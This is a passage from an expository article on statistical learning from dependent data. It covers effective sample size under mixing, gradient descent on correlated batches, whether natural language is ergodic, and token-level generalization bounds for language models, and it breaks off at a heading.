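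Under these assumptions, the excess loss matches the rate for independent data, up to constants, after a start-up period whose length depends on the mixing time. The assumptions allow the dependence between observations to decay as slowly as polynomially in the time gap between them.

### A sharper account of the price

Realizability is a strong assumption, and Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, removed it for stationary β-mixing data and squared error. They require a class that is convex or realizable, and a condition on rare regions much like the previous one. For a model with $d$ parameters, the leading term of the excess loss is a multiple of

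$$V\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Let $W_i$ be the error of the best model in the class on observation $i$, and let $g$ be a direction in which the model could change, scaled to have mean square 1. Then $V$ is the largest variance of $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i W_i\,g(X_i)$ over all such $g$. The mixing time appears only in terms that shrink faster than the leading term as $n$ grows.

If the errors are martingale differences with constant variance, $V$ equals that variance and the rate is the same as for independent data. If the errors are correlated, $V$ also includes their correlations. For example, when we estimate the mean of the autoregressive series, the candidates are constants, the best constant is the mean, and its errors are as persistent as the series itself. At $\varphi = 0.99$, $V$ is then 199 times the variance of the series, so 10,000 points estimate the mean about as precisely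 as 50 independent ones. A forecaster who uses the dependence of $X_{t+1}$ on $X_t$ has independent errors, so the dependence doesn't slow learning.

Ziemann and colleagues still cut the sequence into blocks, but they use the variance of a block's average as well as its range. Suppose we average a million independent values of $+1$ or $-1$ in blocks of 100. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a block's average, which still runs from $-1$ to 1, so its 95% margin is 0.024, as if we had only 10,000 values. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of a block's average, which is 1/100, and its margin is 0.004. Much of the loss from blocking therefore comes from the inequality, not the data. Most of the work in the paper is making the Bernstein argument hold for all models in a class at once.

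These conditions can be hard to check. In *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also note that for general smooth function classes, the known start-up period can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### When the division is unavoidable

Dependence sometimes does slow learning by the full amount. The simplest case, which Ziemann and colleagues mention, is a sequence that repeats every observation several times in a row, like the earlier list that recorded each coin toss 100 times.

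Bresler and colleagues proved a lower bound for linear regression on inputs from a Markov chain. If the best linear model is not the true relation, so that its errors depend on the input, then for every method there is a chain on which the excess loss is at least a constant times $\tau\sigma^2d/T$, where $\sigma^2$ is the mean square of those errors. That is $\tau$ times the rate for independent data. The proof constructs two chains that will probably generate identical data up to time $T$ but have different best models. Intuitively, while a chain stays in one region, a wrong model repeats the same error, and a hundred repetitions give no more information than one about how the errors average out across regions.

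If the noise is independent of the input, the floor drops to $\sigma^2d/T$, which does not depend on the mixing time $\tau$. Another part of the error still does, because a learner that starts from the wrong parameters needs data that correct them. In the worst case, collecting these data takes on the order of $\kappa\tau$ steps even without noise, where $\kappa$ is large when the inputs hardly vary in some direction. With $\tau = 1{,}000$ and $\kappa = 10$, a trajectory much shorter than 10,000 steps may never visit the states that provide these data.

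A long mixing time does not always mean that the process rarely visits each state, however. Suppose a walker goes round a circle of 100 places, moving one place on with probability 0.999 at each step and otherwise standing still. The walker sees every place in about 100 steps, but its position stays predictable for so long that the mixing time is about half a million steps. If the task is to learn a fixed label for each place, dividing the sample size by the mixing time gives an effective sample size that is far too small.

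*Generalization for slowly mixing processes* analyses an example of this kind and gives a bound in which the mixing time is only added to the required sample size. The bound uses the largest loss on the observed data instead of the average, and adds an estimate, computed from the trajectory, of how far new data typically fall from the data already seen. It is useful when training error is close to zero and the data have few real degrees of freedom, as with images of one rotating object. If the process rarely returns to states it has visited, the estimated distance shrinks slowly and the advantage disappears.

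### Many trajectories

Text and robot recordings usually come as many separate sequences. With $m$ independent sequences of length $T$, the guaranteed rate depends on the analyst's assumptions. The table uses 1,000 sequences of 10,000 steps and a mixing time of 500.

| Assumption, beyond independence between sequences | Effective sample size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | $m$ | 1,000 |
| Each sequence mixes in $\tau$ steps | $mT/\tau$ | 20,000 |
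| The model class contains the true distribution, and each sequence's information about every parameter grows in proportion to $T$ | $mT$ | 10,000,000 |

Shekhtman and colleagues proved the last rate for maximum likelihood, which for a language model means minimising the average next-token loss. The sequences need not mix, but the class has to satisfy some smoothness conditions and $m$ has to be large enough.

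The "information" here is Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when a parameter moves. The information in a sequence is the sum of what each step adds given the steps before it. The proof first treats each sequence as a single draw and shows that the squared distance between the fitted and true distributions over whole sequences is of order $1/m$. Near the true parameters, that squared distance is about a quarter of the squared parameter error weighted by the Fisher information. If the information grows like $T$, the squared parameter error is of order $1/(mT)$.

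The two-coin process has parameters of both kinds. Suppose we generate 100 sequences of 10,000 tosses, choosing a coin at random for each sequence. About 50 sequences come from each coin, so we can estimate each coin's bias with a standard error of about 0.0007. But the data contain only 100 choices of coin, so our estimate of how often each coin is chosen has a standard error of 0.05. Longer sequences would reduce the first standard error but not the second.

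In linear systems whose states explode, least squares on a single trajectory can fail to converge to the right matrix, however long the trajectory is. Using several trajectories can fix this. Shekhtman and colleagues cite an earlier result that least squares reaches the $mT$ rate for any matrix once the number of trajectories is at least a multiple of the dimension.

They applied their theorem to a mixture of two-state Markov chains and to a simplified sequence model with linear attention, among other cases. Their result is about recovering the true parameters of a correctly specified model. It does not cover a model class that excludes the true distribution, where correlated errors can make dependence slow learning again.

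### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, generated data from autoregressive series with $\varphi$ equal to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and plotted error against sample size on a logarithmic plot. Stronger dependence gave larger errors at every sample size, but the three curves had similar slopes. When they replaced $n$ with $n(1-\varphi)/(1+\varphi)$, the effective sample size for a mean, the curves fell on top of each other.

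Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, used the same formula and found that dependence helped. They trained convolutional networks to predict the next value of an autoregressive series from the previous 32, choosing series lengths so that the effective sample sizes were equal. At an effective size of 2,000, the gap between test and training error averaged 0.018 under stronger dependence ($\varphi = 0.8$) and 0.074 under weaker dependence ($\varphi = 0.2$). They suggest that the networks exploit temporal regularities.

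A simpler explanation is that the series with $\varphi = 0.8$ had more data. It needed 18,000 points to reach the same effective size that the other series reached with 3,000. Effective size is the right measure for estimating a mean, but for one-step forecasts with independent noise, the raw number of points matters. Six times as much data should make the gap about six times smaller, and the measured gap was about four times smaller.

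The difference is also less certain than Gahtan and Bronstein report. They give a p-value below 0.001, but their printed means and standard deviations, with 12 runs in each group, give a value of about 0.045. They also used the test loss to decide when to stop training, which makes the gaps look smaller than they would be on fresh data.

The theory predicts Bi and Calhoun's collapse when the model's errors are correlated. With independent noise, the three curves should agree at equal $n$ after the start-up period. So the two experiments need not conflict, but neither shows that one formula for effective sample size suits every learning task.

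### What correlated batches do to gradient descent

So far the learner could use all its data at once. Stochastic gradient descent instead takes a small step after each batch, and if the batches arrive in time order, consecutive steps use similar data.

Suppose a machine alternates between two modes that last 1,000 steps each. In the first mode the input is always 1 and the correct answer is 1, and in the second the input is always 2 and the correct answer is 0. The model predicts $w$ times the input, and the best single value is $w = 0.2$, with a mean squared error of 0.40. Gradient descent in time order, with a step size of 0.1, drives $w$ almost to 1 during the first mode and almost to 0 during the second. The average of $w$ over the whole run is about 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.63. More data do not help, because the cycle repeats. If the same observations arrive in random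 order, the average of $w$ settles at 0.2.

Bresler and colleagues proved that for some fast-mixing Markov chains, gradient descent with a constant step size has an error proportional to the step size that never goes away, even with averaging. Linear regression on independent data has no such bias.

When the noise is independent of the inputs, the bias is not the problem, but constant-step gradient descent can still have an error $\tau$ times larger than the best method's. They analysed several repairs:

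- **Dropping data.** The learner uses one observation in every $K$, with $K$ somewhat larger than the mixing time. If the model is wrong, this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, although it throws nearly everything away.
- **Parallel copies.** The learner trains $K$ models, gives each one every $K$-th observation, and averages them. No data go to waste, and with independent noise the $\tau$ disappears from the noise term.
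- **Experience replay.** The learner stores a stretch of the sequence in a buffer and takes its training steps on random draws from it.

Bresler and colleagues studied replay on an autoregressive series with $d$ coordinates. Consecutive inputs point in nearly the same direction, so each step in time order mostly repeats the previous correction, while random draws from a long buffer cover more directions. In their theorem, replay replaces the mixing time $\tau$ with $\sqrt\tau$. They simulated 10 coordinates with a mixing time of roughly 30,000. The error began to fall steadily after about $d\sqrt\tau$ observations (some 2,000) with replay and about $d\tau$ (some 300,000) without it.

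The simulation is better evidence than the theorem for settings like this one. At the simulated level of persistence, the theorem applies only with a buffer of at least $10^{14}$ observations, but the simulation used 10,000.

A buffer only helps if it is long enough. In the two-mode example, a buffer of the latest 100 steps would nearly always contain data from only one mode.

### Replay in deep Q-learning

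Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each possible action. In replay, a standard part of the method, the program stores its experience and trains on random minibatches from it. Earlier analyses treated these minibatches as independent data. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, assume only that dependence within a minibatch fades exponentially.

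The error bound for dependent data falls like $n^{-s/(2s+2d)}$, compared with $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ for independent data, where $s$ measures the smoothness of the function being learned and $d$ is its effective dimension. With $s = 2$ and $d = 4$, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data instead of 16.

The result is an upper bound, so it does not establish that deep Q-learning is that much slower. The extra $d$ comes from a step that squares the logarithm of the number of representative networks, while the independent-data bound uses the same logarithm unsquared. Elsewhere in the same proof, exponentially fading dependence only reduces the effective sample size from $n$ to about $n/\log n$.

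Halgryn and colleagues also estimated the dependence in three standard test environments. It faded quickly along the program's own path in FrozenLake and LunarLander, and slowly in CartPole. It faded roughly exponentially in the minibatches in all three, but did not vanish. These minibatches came from a sampler that draws contiguous blocks. The proof does not cover the usual sampler, which draws with replacement and so can pick the same observation twice.

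### What shuffling cannot add

Shuffling a sequence can't add information about the process that generated it, and may remove some. The best learner with the original order does at least as well as any learner with the shuffled copy, because it could shuffle the data itself. Shuffling helps gradient descent because gradient descent uses ordered data badly.

Shuffling the data changes neither the average loss of a fixed model nor that average's distance from the expected loss. If we shuffle 10,000 points of the series with $\varphi = 0.99$, their average is still only about as accurate as the average of 50 independent points. Shuffling spreads the correlations between neighbours evenly over all pairs of points, so every pair now has a correlation of about 0.02. An analyst who saw only the shuffled data would estimate correlations near zero at every gap and wrongly treat the points as independent.

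Shuffling can also destroy information. If we shuffle the individual values of the series, we can no longer estimate $\varphi$. Shuffling the pairs $(X_t, X_{t+1})$ doesn't change the least-squares estimate, because its formula only uses sums over the pairs.

Choosing test points at random causes a different problem. A test point from the middle of the series usually has both neighbours in the training set. A prediction from both neighbours can have about half the squared error of the best forecast from the past, so a model that has memorised its training data may score better than any forecaster could. Gahtan and Bronstein avoided this by training on the first 80% of each series and testing on the rest.

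## Does written text meet the conditions?

A language model's average loss is an average of negative log probabilities. One theorem about such averages assumes that the source is stationary and ergodic. Neither assumption is easy to check for written text, because nobody knows the distribution that text comes from.

### The theorem for log probabilities

The entropy of a random observation is the expected value of $-\log_2$ of its probability, or equivalently the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true distribution. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of the 0.7 coin has 0.88 bits. In a stationary process, the entropy of the next observation given the previous $n$ never rises as $n$ grows, because extra context can't increase such a forecaster's expected loss. This entropy therefore has a limit $h$, called the entropy rate. The entropy of a block of $n$ observations,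 divided by $n$, tends to the same limit.

The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem states that if a process with finitely many possible values is stationary and ergodic, then with probability one

$$-\frac1n\log_2 P(X_1,\dots,X_n)\;\to\;h.$$

Claude Shannon proved a version for Markov chains in 1948, Brockway McMillan extended it to ergodic processes in 1953, and Leo Breiman proved convergence with probability one in 1957. For i.i.d. observations, the theorem is the strong law applied to $-\log_2 P(X_t)$. For dependent observations, Birkhoff's theorem does not apply directly, because the probability at step $t$ depends on all $t-1$ earlier observations, so the function being averaged changes at every step. The proof applies Birkhoff's theorem to the log-probability given the infinite past and shows that the average difference from the log-probability given the finite past goes to zero.

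In the earlier coastal weather example, $h$ is 0.47 bits per day. A typical record of 1,000 days therefore has a probability of about $2^{-469}$. Of the $2^{1000}$ possible records, about $2^{469}$ typical ones account for nearly all the probability.

If the process is stationary but not ergodic, the average tends to the entropy rate of the component that generated the sequence. In the two-town example, it tends to 0.47 bits on the coast and 0.20 bits in the desert. In the two-coin example, it tends to 0.88 bits in every sequence, because a 0.3 coin and a 0.7 coin are equally unpredictable. So even if the losses on all long texts settled near one number, that would not prove text is ergodic.

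A real model does not have access to $P$. But if it reads a fixed number of earlier tokens, its loss is a fixed function of a short stretch of text. On a stationary ergodic source, its average loss therefore tends to its expected loss, which is at least $h$.

Text is not literally stationary, since documents begin and end, and the first line of an article is unlike the fortieth. In *Excess entropy in natural language*, Dębowski (2018) doubts that anyone can identify a correct reference distribution for natural language. He adds that linguists misuse the concept of entropy when they apply it to a single text, because entropy is a property of a distribution.

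### Text that a model generated

There is one kind of text whose distribution we do know. When a language model writes, it draws each token from a distribution $p_t$ that it has just computed. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the model's average loss on its own text approaches the average entropy of those distributions,

$$-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\log_2 p_t(Y_t)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n H(p_t)\;\to\;0 .$$

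Given the earlier tokens, the expected loss on the next one is $H(p_t)$, so the martingale law applies, and it needs neither stationarity nor ergodicity. Their proof assumes that no token the model can choose has a probability below some floor, such as $10^{-10}$, but a finite vocabulary is enough. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the expected squared loss under the model's own distribution is at most $15.6^2$, so the difference between the average loss and the average entropy over $n$ tokens has a standard deviation of at most $15.6/\sqrt n$ bits.

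In tests on text generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, two openly available models, the average loss stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy, even where the long outputs became repetitive and ungrammatical.

When a model did not write the text, its average loss may not converge to its average entropy. Llama's average loss was several standard deviations above its average entropy on a *Harper's Magazine* article and on a text written by one of OpenAI's models. On an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, the loss was several standard deviations below the average entropy, which was only 0.11 bits because Llama had memorised the book.

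Mudireddy and colleagues suggest using the difference to detect a model's own text, and using Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often the test misses it. That bound treats the tokens as independent draws from the listed distributions, but each distribution depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a model writes at random until its average loss is two standard deviations off, and then repeats one word with certainty. Nearly all long texts from this model will end up at least two standard deviations off, but the bound allows at most one in four.

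The limit also differs from text to text, since a model generating a list of numbers has a different average entropy from one writing dialogue. So the theorem doesn't give an entropy rate, and it gives no information about human writing.

### Ten thousand characters of context

For human text, the obvious measurement is how much a good model's loss keeps falling as its context gets longer. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured this in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, using three published models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and one with 1.7 billion that they trained themselves. They ran all four on nine collections of English, including web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, narratives and poems. The web pages came from C4, a filtered scrape of more than 365 million documents.

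Scheibner and colleagues took the first 4,096 tokens of each document, skipping shorter ones, and averaged the loss at each position. On C4 they averaged over 30,000 documents. The loss, converted to bits per character, is an upper bound on the entropy of the next character given the context.

If text depended only on the last 1,000 characters, a model's loss would stop falling once its context reached that length. On C4, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters for all four models, and three of them agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000. It was still falling on Wikipedia too, and seemed to level off only on the poems. About half of the fall in the models' uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens they could predict almost with certainty.

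The argument that a finite reach implies a plateau assumes stationary text. On C4 the models started reading within 100 characters of the start of each document, so context length was nearly the same as position in the document. The later parts of long web pages may be easier to predict, for instance because they contain lists and repeated notices, and this could explain part of the fall.

A second measurement used no model. The mutual information between two characters is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in encoding the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Scheibner and colleagues estimated it from about a billion pairs of characters at each distance $d$. On C4, the mutual information fell quickly over the first 5 to 10 characters and then slowly, like $d^{-0.12}$, out to thousands of characters. On Wikipedia, it was smaller and dropped more abruptly beyond about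 1,000 characters.

### What such a slow decline would cost

The variance of an average depends on correlations, not on mutual information. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) note in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that, for a symbol with two equally likely values, a weak correlation $\rho$ gives a mutual information of about $\rho^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits. The correlation is therefore proportional to the square root of the mutual information, so a mutual information of only 0.001 bits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.037.

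Suppose that the correlations of some quantity we average over a text are all positive and follow the same rule, and that the power law continues at longer distances. None of this is established for model losses, which can be more or less correlated than the characters themselves. Under these assumptions, the correlation at distance $d$ falls like $d^{-0.06}$. The part of the variance of the average that comes from long-range correlations then falls like $n^{-0.06}$ with text length $n$, by the same integral as for the long-memory series earlier. Since $10^{-0.06} = 0.87$, a text ten times as long reduces that part by only about 13%. Halving it would take a text about 100,000 times as long.

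### Does anything reach across the text?

Characters 10,000 apart in a document can be correlated because they share a topic, a genre and an author, even if neither passage influences the other. Suppose that digits make up 2% of the characters in stories and 10% in product lists, that a corpus contains equal amounts of both, and that characters within each document are independent. This is the two-coin process, so across the corpus, whether one character is a digit has a correlation of 0.028 with whether any other character in the same document is a digit, at every distance.

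Scheibner and colleagues raise this alternative. They imagine a hidden variable shared by the whole text, which the model estimates more precisely as the context grows. The loss then falls with context even though distant passages don't interact directly. They point out that, because C4 shows no plateau, the entropy remaining once the hidden variable is known must be very small, less than half a bit per character.

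A mixture gives constant mutual information at large distances, whereas the measured information falls slowly. Under $d^{-0.12}$, a hundredfold increase in distance reduces it by 42%, and a constant plus a slowly fading remainder could look very similar over that range. The smaller values for Wikipedia are also consistent with a mixture, since an encyclopedia varies less in genre and style from page to page than the web does. The estimates for C4 used only segments of 37,000 characters, so they describe documents of 6,000 words or more, which are unusual among web pages.

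Kühn and Rosenow describe a third possibility, in which distant passages are related through a hierarchy. In their artificial language, a symbol at the top of a tree generates the symbols below it, which generate others, down to the tokens. We might think of the levels as a topic, its subtopics and the words. Dependence between two tokens fades exponentially with the number of links between them in the tree. That number grows only with the logarithm of their distance in the text, so the dependence fades as a power of the distance. In generated sequences of 1,024 tokens, they found that a power law fitted well at every randomness setting they tried.

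In a simplified version with two symbols, they give a formula for the exponent. An exponent of 0.12 would require each link in the tree to preserve about 98% of the correlation. This kind of hierarchy has no lasting topic, because the influence of anything high in the tree eventually fades. An average over one endless text would then converge to the overall mean, though extremely slowly.

### The library book

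Łukasz Dębowski argues that texts have lasting topics. In *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (Dębowski, 2017), he imagines choosing a book at random from a library. The word "bijection" is frequent in a book on mathematics, and "fossil" is frequent in one on paleontology. If the book went on forever and kept to its subject, the long-run frequencies of such keywords would depend on which book was chosen, so the process would not be ergodic.

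One coin toss can choose between two topics, but a library covers very many topics. Dębowski calls a stationary process strongly non-ergodic if it takes infinitely many independent fair coin tosses to specify the topic, and if a reader could work out the result of each toss from a long enough stretch of text, starting anywhere.

His standard example is the Santa Fe process. Before the text begins, coin tosses settle the answers to infinitely many yes-or-no questions. Each token consists of a question number and its answer. The question numbers are drawn independently, and the probability of drawing question $k$ is proportional to $1/k^\alpha$ for some $\alpha > 1$. The number of answers revealed after $n$ tokens grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, 10,000 tokens reveal about 138 answers and a million reveal about 1,380.

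This growth distinguishes the Santa Fe process from simpler mixtures. Suppose a document has 100 adjustable features, such as the frequencies of certain words, and a forecaster has to learn them while reading. By a standard approximation, the extra loss at token $n$ is about $72/n$ bits. It is 0.36 bits after 200 tokens and 0.036 after 2,000, so the loss soon levels off. In the Santa Fe process with $\alpha = 2$, the next token answers a new question with probability $0.69/\sqrt n$, and each new answer adds one bit of loss. A hundred times as much context reduces the extra loss only tenfold, and the loss keeps falling slowly because there is always more to learn. A slow fall like the one on C4 is easier to explain if the amount to learn grows with the text.

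### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1951 Shannon published estimates of how well people guess the next letter of English given up to about 100 earlier ones. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg plotted these estimates on logarithmic axes and saw a dozen points on a roughly straight line. He conjectured that the entropy of a text of $n$ characters grows like $\sqrt n$, and that this continues for all $n$.

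If Hilberg was right, the entropy rate of English is zero, and an ideal reader with enough context could predict the next character almost perfectly. If so, the reader's uncertainty should fall tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues measured a loss that falls much more slowly at long range than the short-range data would suggest.

A weaker form of the conjecture allows a positive entropy rate and applies the power law only to the rest,

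$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - hn \;\approx\; n^\beta, \qquad 0<\beta<1,$$

where $\approx$ means growth at the same power. The Santa Fe process satisfies it with $\beta = 1/\alpha$. No source with finitely many hidden states does, because if it has $s$ states, its past carries at most $\log_2 s$ bits of information about its future.

Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, reviews the evidence on whether $h$ is zero and finds it inconclusive. Shannon's data stop at 100 letters. A large study of language models' losses suggested that $h$ is zero, but that result depended on fitting a curve with an unknown constant, and such fits can be numerically unstable.

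For the power law itself, Dębowski has a theorem that, roughly, the number of independent facts a reader can infer from a text grows no faster than the number of distinct word-like strings that a certain compression program finds in it. In 35 plays by Shakespeare, the number of these strings grew in steps, roughly as a power of the length, but it did not follow this pattern when he shuffled the characters. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the number of facts, so many such strings do not imply many facts, and he describes the step to natural language as weak inductive inference.

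### The same growth from ergodic sources

Even if the power law holds, text may still be ergodic, because Dębowski has constructed ergodic processes with the same growth.

The simplest variant of the Santa Fe process uses the same fixed list of answers in every text, instead of tossing new coins for each text. With the answers fixed, the tokens are i.i.d., and a single endless text looks the same as one from the original process. Written language presumably contains both facts that are fixed across texts and facts that vary between them. The capital of France is the same in every document, but the name of the murderer varies from one detective novel to the next. A model can learn the first kind of fact from other documents but has to find the second kind in the context.

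In another variant, each answer occasionally flips at random. This process is mixing, and therefore ergodic. If each answer flips rarely enough compared with how often the text mentions it, the information shared by neighbouring stretches of text still grows as the same power of their length. Dębowski compares the changing answers to culture or geography, which change slowly while texts repeatedly describe them.

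Multiperiodic processes are ergodic but not mixing, and their entropy rate is zero. They work like a clock with infinitely many hands that move at different speeds from random starting positions. Each token is the number of the hand that passes noon, so the starting positions determine the whole sequence. The tokens reveal these positions one after another, at a power-law rate.

Power-law growth is compatible with a source that is non-ergodic, ergodic without mixing, or mixing, and the entropy rate can be zero or positive. More text from one source would not show whether the source is ergodic, because the frequencies in one infinite sequence always describe an ergodic process. Many separate texts can show that frequencies differ between documents, but not whether the differences would last in infinitely long documents, because no such documents exist.

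*Pretraining* data, the text on which developers first train a language model, are a clearer case because people assemble them. *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes these data as non-ergodic and argues that this makes it useful for a model to infer from the context what kind of text it is processing. The description fits sequences that each come from one document. But if a developer draws whole documents independently from a fixed pool and joins them into one long stream, the stream meets the condition by construction. Its averages converge to the average over the pool, which depends on the texts the pool contains.

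Differences between documents can also be too small to matter in a small corpus but important in a larger one. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) models a corpus in which each document has its own grammar, a random variation on a shared one. It notes that the result depends on whether the limit of small variation or the limit of a large corpus is taken first. Similarly, coins with biases of 0.499 and 0.501 are practically indistinguishable after 10,000 tosses but easy to tell apart after ten million.

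### Recent evidence from single texts

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) compares estimates of the entropy rate from individual texts, including a collection of fiction. The estimates vary less between texts as the texts get longer, as the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem predicts for a single ergodic source. Long texts within one genre therefore seem to be about equally predictable, though they could still differ in other ways, as the two coins do.

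Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, measured how often strings of each length recur within a text, and used this to estimate how entropy grows with string length. She used four sets of 100 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, with average lengths from 35,000 to 594,000 characters. A power of the logarithm of the string length often fitted this growth as well as or better than a power of the length itself, especially in longer texts. The two forms differ greatly for long strings. As the string length $m$ goes from 100 to 10,000 characters, $\sqrt m$ grows tenfold and $(\log m)^2$ only fourfold.

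These fits cannot decide Hilberg's conjecture. In one novel of 587,000 characters, no string longer than about 60 characters recurred, so the fit covered a shorter range than Shannon's data. Tanaka-Ishii also left out the linear term $hn$, which can't be separated from the rest using short strings, so the fits give no estimate of the entropy rate. The average exponents hardly changed with text length, but the exponents of individual texts varied a lot. Exponents varied less among texts generated by OpenAI's models, and they rose from the older and smaller models to GPT-5.

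### More documents or longer ones

The disputed question matters little for estimating an average over all text, because with a very long memory, as with the two coins, the number of sequences matters far more than their length. Suppose a quantity has variance 1 per token and a correlation of $0.02\,d^{-0.06}$ between tokens $d$ apart in the same document, and that documents are independent. An average over 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.0039. Making every document ten times as long lowers it to 0.0036, while collecting ten times as many documents lowers it to 0.0012.

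The size of the correlation is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it as long as the correlation persists. The comparison also assumes that the documents are independent. Ten copies of one press release count as one document, and a thousand pages from one website may count as only a few independent documents.

Longer documents help when a model has to continue one particular document, such as a 300-page report. They are also the only direct evidence of how text depends on what came thousands of characters earlier, since joining unrelated short documents creates no such dependence. As Scheibner and colleagues trained their model, its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly.

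## What has been proved about language models trained on tokens?

Training picks one model out of an enormous class by its average loss on a corpus, so a guarantee about that model needs a uniform law. The class of models with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each has $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ members, and the earlier bound for a finite class depends on the natural logarithm of that number, about 78 billion. That bound applies the same penalty to every model. A compression bound instead bases each model's penalty on the size of the file it compresses to, and this has given tighter bounds.

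### The price of a model is its file size

The bound for a finite class gives each model an equal share of the allowed probability of failure $\delta$. Unequal shares work too, as long as we fix them before seeing the data and they add up to at most 1. Suppose we choose a file format in which no complete file is the beginning of a longer one. By a standard result, Kraft's inequality, a share of $2^{-C}$ for each file of $C$ bits meets the condition. We then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with failure probability $\delta 2^{-C}$ and add up the failures. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $f$ satisfies

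$$R(f) \le \hat R_n(f) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{C(f)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $C(f)$ is the size of its file in bits, $n$ is the number of independent observations and $\Delta$ is the range of the loss.

For example, suppose a spam filter fits into 1,000 bits and was trained on a million independent emails. With 95% confidence, its expected error rate is at most 1.9 percentage points above its error rate on those emails. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it also holds for a network with a billion weights if a 1,000-bit program can generate them.

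### Documents or tokens

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, so the 2023 paper *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* counted each document, not each token, as one observation. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, a model had to be compressed into a tiny file to get a useful bound. The paper obtained such bounds only for drastically compressed versions of GPT-2, which no longer wrote English (one sample begins "th he the startedt at its").

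The choice of unit matters even more for larger models. Take a model with 7 billion weights rounded to 2 bits each, so that its file has 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and we blend in 1% of uniform probability as before, the next-token loss has a range of about 21.6 bits. Suppose the corpus has 1.2 trillion tokens in a billion documents. If every token counts as an observation, the size term in the bound is

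$$21.6\sqrt{\frac{14\times10^9\times 0.693}{2\times 1.2\times10^{12}}} \approx 1.4 \text{ bits}.$$

If only the documents count, it is about 48 bits, more than twice the largest possible loss. To bring it back to 1.4 bits, the file would have to shrink 1,200-fold, to about 1.5 megabytes.

A sharper inequality could not make a bound based on the number of documents useful here. Half of the 14 billion bits, or seven bits per document, is enough to store a lookup table (a Bloom filter) that recognises every training document by its opening words and mistakes only about 3.5% of other documents for training documents. A program could predict well on documents the table recognises and give sensible words tiny probabilities on the rest. Its average loss on the training documents would be low, but its expected loss on new documents would be high. Nobody expects training to produce such a program,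 but a bound based only on file size must also hold for it.

### The token-level theorem

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $f$ satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n E\big[-\log_2 p_f(X_t\mid x_{<t})\,\big|\,x_{<t}\big] \;\le\; -\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \log_2 p_f(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;+\; \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

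The left side is the average conditional loss. To compute it, we would keep every context $x_{<t}$ as it occurred in the corpus, take the model's expected loss on a next token $X_t$ drawn from the true distribution given that context, and average over all the contexts. The sum on the right is the average loss on the corpus, which training minimises.

$P(f)$ is the model's share of the failure probability. Lotfi and colleagues use $\ln(1/P(f)) \le C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$, where $C$ is the model's compressed size in bits and the small term $2\ln C$ accounts for encoding the file's length. $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of the loss ranges at the individual tokens.

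The proof applies Azuma–Hoeffding to each fixed model $f$, with failure probability $\delta P(f)$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ over all models, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds for every model at once, including the one that training selects.

Like Azuma–Hoeffding, the theorem holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues assume that the documents are independent only to simplify the contexts. They join the documents with a marker token and prevent the model from reading anything before the latest marker, so its prediction depends only on the current document. Because the documents are independent, the next token's true distribution also depends only on the current document.

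The theorem needs a bounded loss, so Lotfi and colleagues blend in a uniform distribution as before, a step they call prediction smoothing. If the uniform distribution has weight $\alpha$ and the vocabulary has $W$ tokens, the range of the loss is $\log_2(1+(1-\alpha)W/\alpha)$ bits. For a vocabulary of 32,000, raising $\alpha$ from 1% to 10% cuts the range from 21.6 to 18.1 bits, but it also raises the most that smoothing can add to the loss on a token from 0.014 to 0.15 bits. In the example above, the size term would fall by about 0.22 bits, which is more than the added loss, so the stronger smoothing would be worthwhile. Lotfi and colleagues also add an output to the network that chooses $\alpha$ separately for each token.

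### The numbers

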